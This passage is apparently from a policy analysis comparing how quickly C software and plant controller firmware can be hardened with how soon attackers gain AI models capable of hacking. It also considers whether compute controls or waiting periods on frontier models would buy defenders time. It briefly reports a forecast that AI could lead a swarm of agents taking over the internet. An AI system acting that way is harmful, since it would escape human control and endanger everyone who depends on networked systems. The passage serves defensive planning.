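The library will be too late if it misses even one release, because it then has to wait another 26 weeks. Distributors may also be slow to accept a replacement. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a nonprofit that develops memory-safe software, was still building its tools in 2023. Its version of `sudo`, the command that runs a program with administrator rights, became Ubuntu's default in late 2025 (ISRG, *Four Years of Momentum*, 2026). Part of that delay was development, since people wrote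 the software by hand, but 13 weeks is plausible only if a distributor already wants the new version.

Averages also hide the plants that take longest. If half of the plants still on the old firmware skip the update at each yearly stop, 50% have the new firmware a year after its release, 75% after two years and 87.5% after three, and an attacker can look for the rest. The time in *w* also passes whether or not anyone has started work, so a project that spends six months looking for funding uses up the library's entire 26 weeks.

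Isolating a controller from the internet avoids most of these steps. If a technician can do this within four weeks, the plant is much safer from remote attackers well before the deadline, even though the controller still runs its old C firmware.

### The repair backlog

Repairing existing C code avoids the translation step, but maintainers are fixing flaws slowly. As far as Anthropic knew, 4,458 of the flaws it had reported were still unfixed on November 2, 2026. If maintainers kept fixing 3.2 flaws a day and receiving 21 new reports, the backlog would grow by about 18 a day and reach about 11,000 in a year.

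That projection depends heavily on both rates staying the same. The table shows what happens if fixing speeds up or reports stop:

| Flaws fixed per day | New reports per day | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | None | 3.8 years |
| 3.2 | 21 | Never |
| 3.2, doubling every six months | None | 16 months |
| 3.2, doubling every six months | 21 | 29 months |

The doubling is hypothetical, but maintainers have been fixing flaws faster. They fixed 324 between May 22 and the September audit, and 208 in the much shorter time from then to November 2. Better patches or more paid engineers could speed up the work further. Reports could also come in faster, because Anthropic had 32,879 candidates it hadn't yet reported, and stronger models will find others.

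A straight-line estimate also gives every flaw equal weight. If maintainers fix the 100 most dangerous flaws first, users may be much safer while the backlog barely shrinks. Thousands of fixes would do little good if one easily exploited flaw remained in a widely used program. The count also leaves out installation, which comes after a fix is released and is the longest step for a plant controller.

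### How long before attackers catch up

The time available depends on which attackers the software must withstand. In a report written after the US executive order of June 2026, CSIS says it is difficult to estimate when China will have models that match the hacking skills of Mythos and GPT-5.5. It says most assessments suggest that China either already has such models or will develop them in "slightly less than a year", which would be around mid-2027 at the latest. But American companies have since built models that are much stronger attackers than those two.

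Criminals are more likely to depend on models they can download. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the leading closed models, models as capable as the best of December 2026 would be available to everyone between April and July 2027. AISI's caution about unusually large advances applies here too, so the gap could be longer.

Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026) reported in September that Amodei had warned that within six to 12 months, or by March to September 2027, AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. His forecast is about the strongest models and doesn't cover when criminals would have such a system.

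All of these estimates leave far less time than the controller's 132 weeks. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has modelled the effects of several proposals that would extend the time available by slowing AI development.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimate that a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even a postponement three times as long would make no practical difference to a water company.

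Waiting periods would do more. Under this proposal, a company may not use a new frontier model for AI research until some time after building it. The modelled effects are:

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
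| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year | Rapid self-improvement of AI |

The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They say the delay would be short because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals wouldn't gain the "extra year or two" he had hoped slowing down might bring. Their calculation uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it doesn't independently support Lifland's figures. Lifland stresses that the estimates are medians of wide distributions.

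These milestones are not the same as hacking skill. GPT-6.2 Astra already exists, and slower research at OpenAI next year won't reduce its capabilities. The delays matter for stronger future attackers. For present capabilities, *w* depends on how quickly others can build, copy or steal a similar model.

Slowing American companies could also help with that. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that doing so would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is plausible for companies that rely on copying, but a US slowdown would not stop a competitor from making its own discoveries.

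### Whether controls slow defenders too

Controls could leave defenders with less computing power for scanning and translating code, or make them wait longer for better models.

A shortage of computing power is unlikely to hold back translation in countries that can buy AI freely. At Bun's 31 cents a line, translating a billion lines would cost about $310 million. That is a lot for volunteers, but a government or a few large companies could afford it, and they could buy the service from any AI company with a licence for its chips. Defenders in a country under export controls might have to use weaker models or depend on foreign services.

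Some controls would give defenders more computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they use their chips, have an independent auditor check those disclosures, and shift computing power away from making models more capable. In their illustration, a company cuts the share for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. Banks and software companies could use the extra capacity to scan their code. Attackers could be customers too, but the share for classifiers that detect misuse would also rise, from 4% to 11%.

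A delay in better models would set defenders back, though less than one might expect. If the delay doubled the time needed to translate the image library, the library would be ready one week later. A waiting period that delayed attackers by even a month would more than make up for this. Defenders would lose more in the search for subtle flaws, where a new model can find many that its predecessor missed, as Mythos Preview did in Firefox. If a control slowed only the defenders' models, an attacker with an unrestricted one might find those flaws first.

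What a control restricts therefore matters more to defenders than how strict it is overall. A rule that cut off their access to the best existing model, as US export controls temporarily did with Fable, would hurt them immediately. If a rule instead limited building the next model, defenders would still have plenty of work to do with the models they have.

### Whether hardening should replace controls

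There is a good argument that AI will eventually favour defenders, because developers can search their own source code for vulnerabilities before releasing it, leaving attackers only the ones that remain. IFP suggests that the balance could shift significantly towards defence if the cost of removing another vulnerability before release falls close to zero. Rewriting code in safe Rust would add to that advantage.

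This applies best to new software, and to old software that someone is willing to replace. CSIS expects "severe vulnerability" until defences are fully in place, and cites experts who warn that AI introduces new vulnerabilities in over 10% of its coding work. Developers who use AI to write much more code could therefore add flaws while others remove them.

Supporters of slowing AI down see this period as a reason to seek more time. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that society may need an option to gain time, partly to "develop security measures". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but doesn't call for an immediate slowdown. A slowdown would increase *w* without changing the other four terms.

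Truth on the Market's *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* argues that policy already relies too much on limiting chips. It compares AI to malware, which is hard to contain and easy to adapt, and recommends that governments concentrate on hardening and monitoring AI systems where people use them, and that open-source defensive tools be spread more widely. It also warns that controls can protect established companies from competition in the name of national security. These are fair concerns about controls that last many years, because the computing power needed for any given skill keeps falling.

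But hardening could replace controls now only if it were fast enough without them. Suppose a government got manufacturers to check new controller firmware in 13 weeks and release it in another 13, and persuaded every plant to install it at its next annual stop. With two weeks for translation and an average wait of 26 weeks for the stop, the total would be 54 weeks. That is less than half the original 132, but more than twice the 26 weeks available. If controls also delayed attackers by a year, defenders would have 78 weeks, and the average plant would be protected in time. With the delay but without these changes by manufacturers and plants, hardening would still take 132 weeks, and the average plant would be protected 54 weeks too late.
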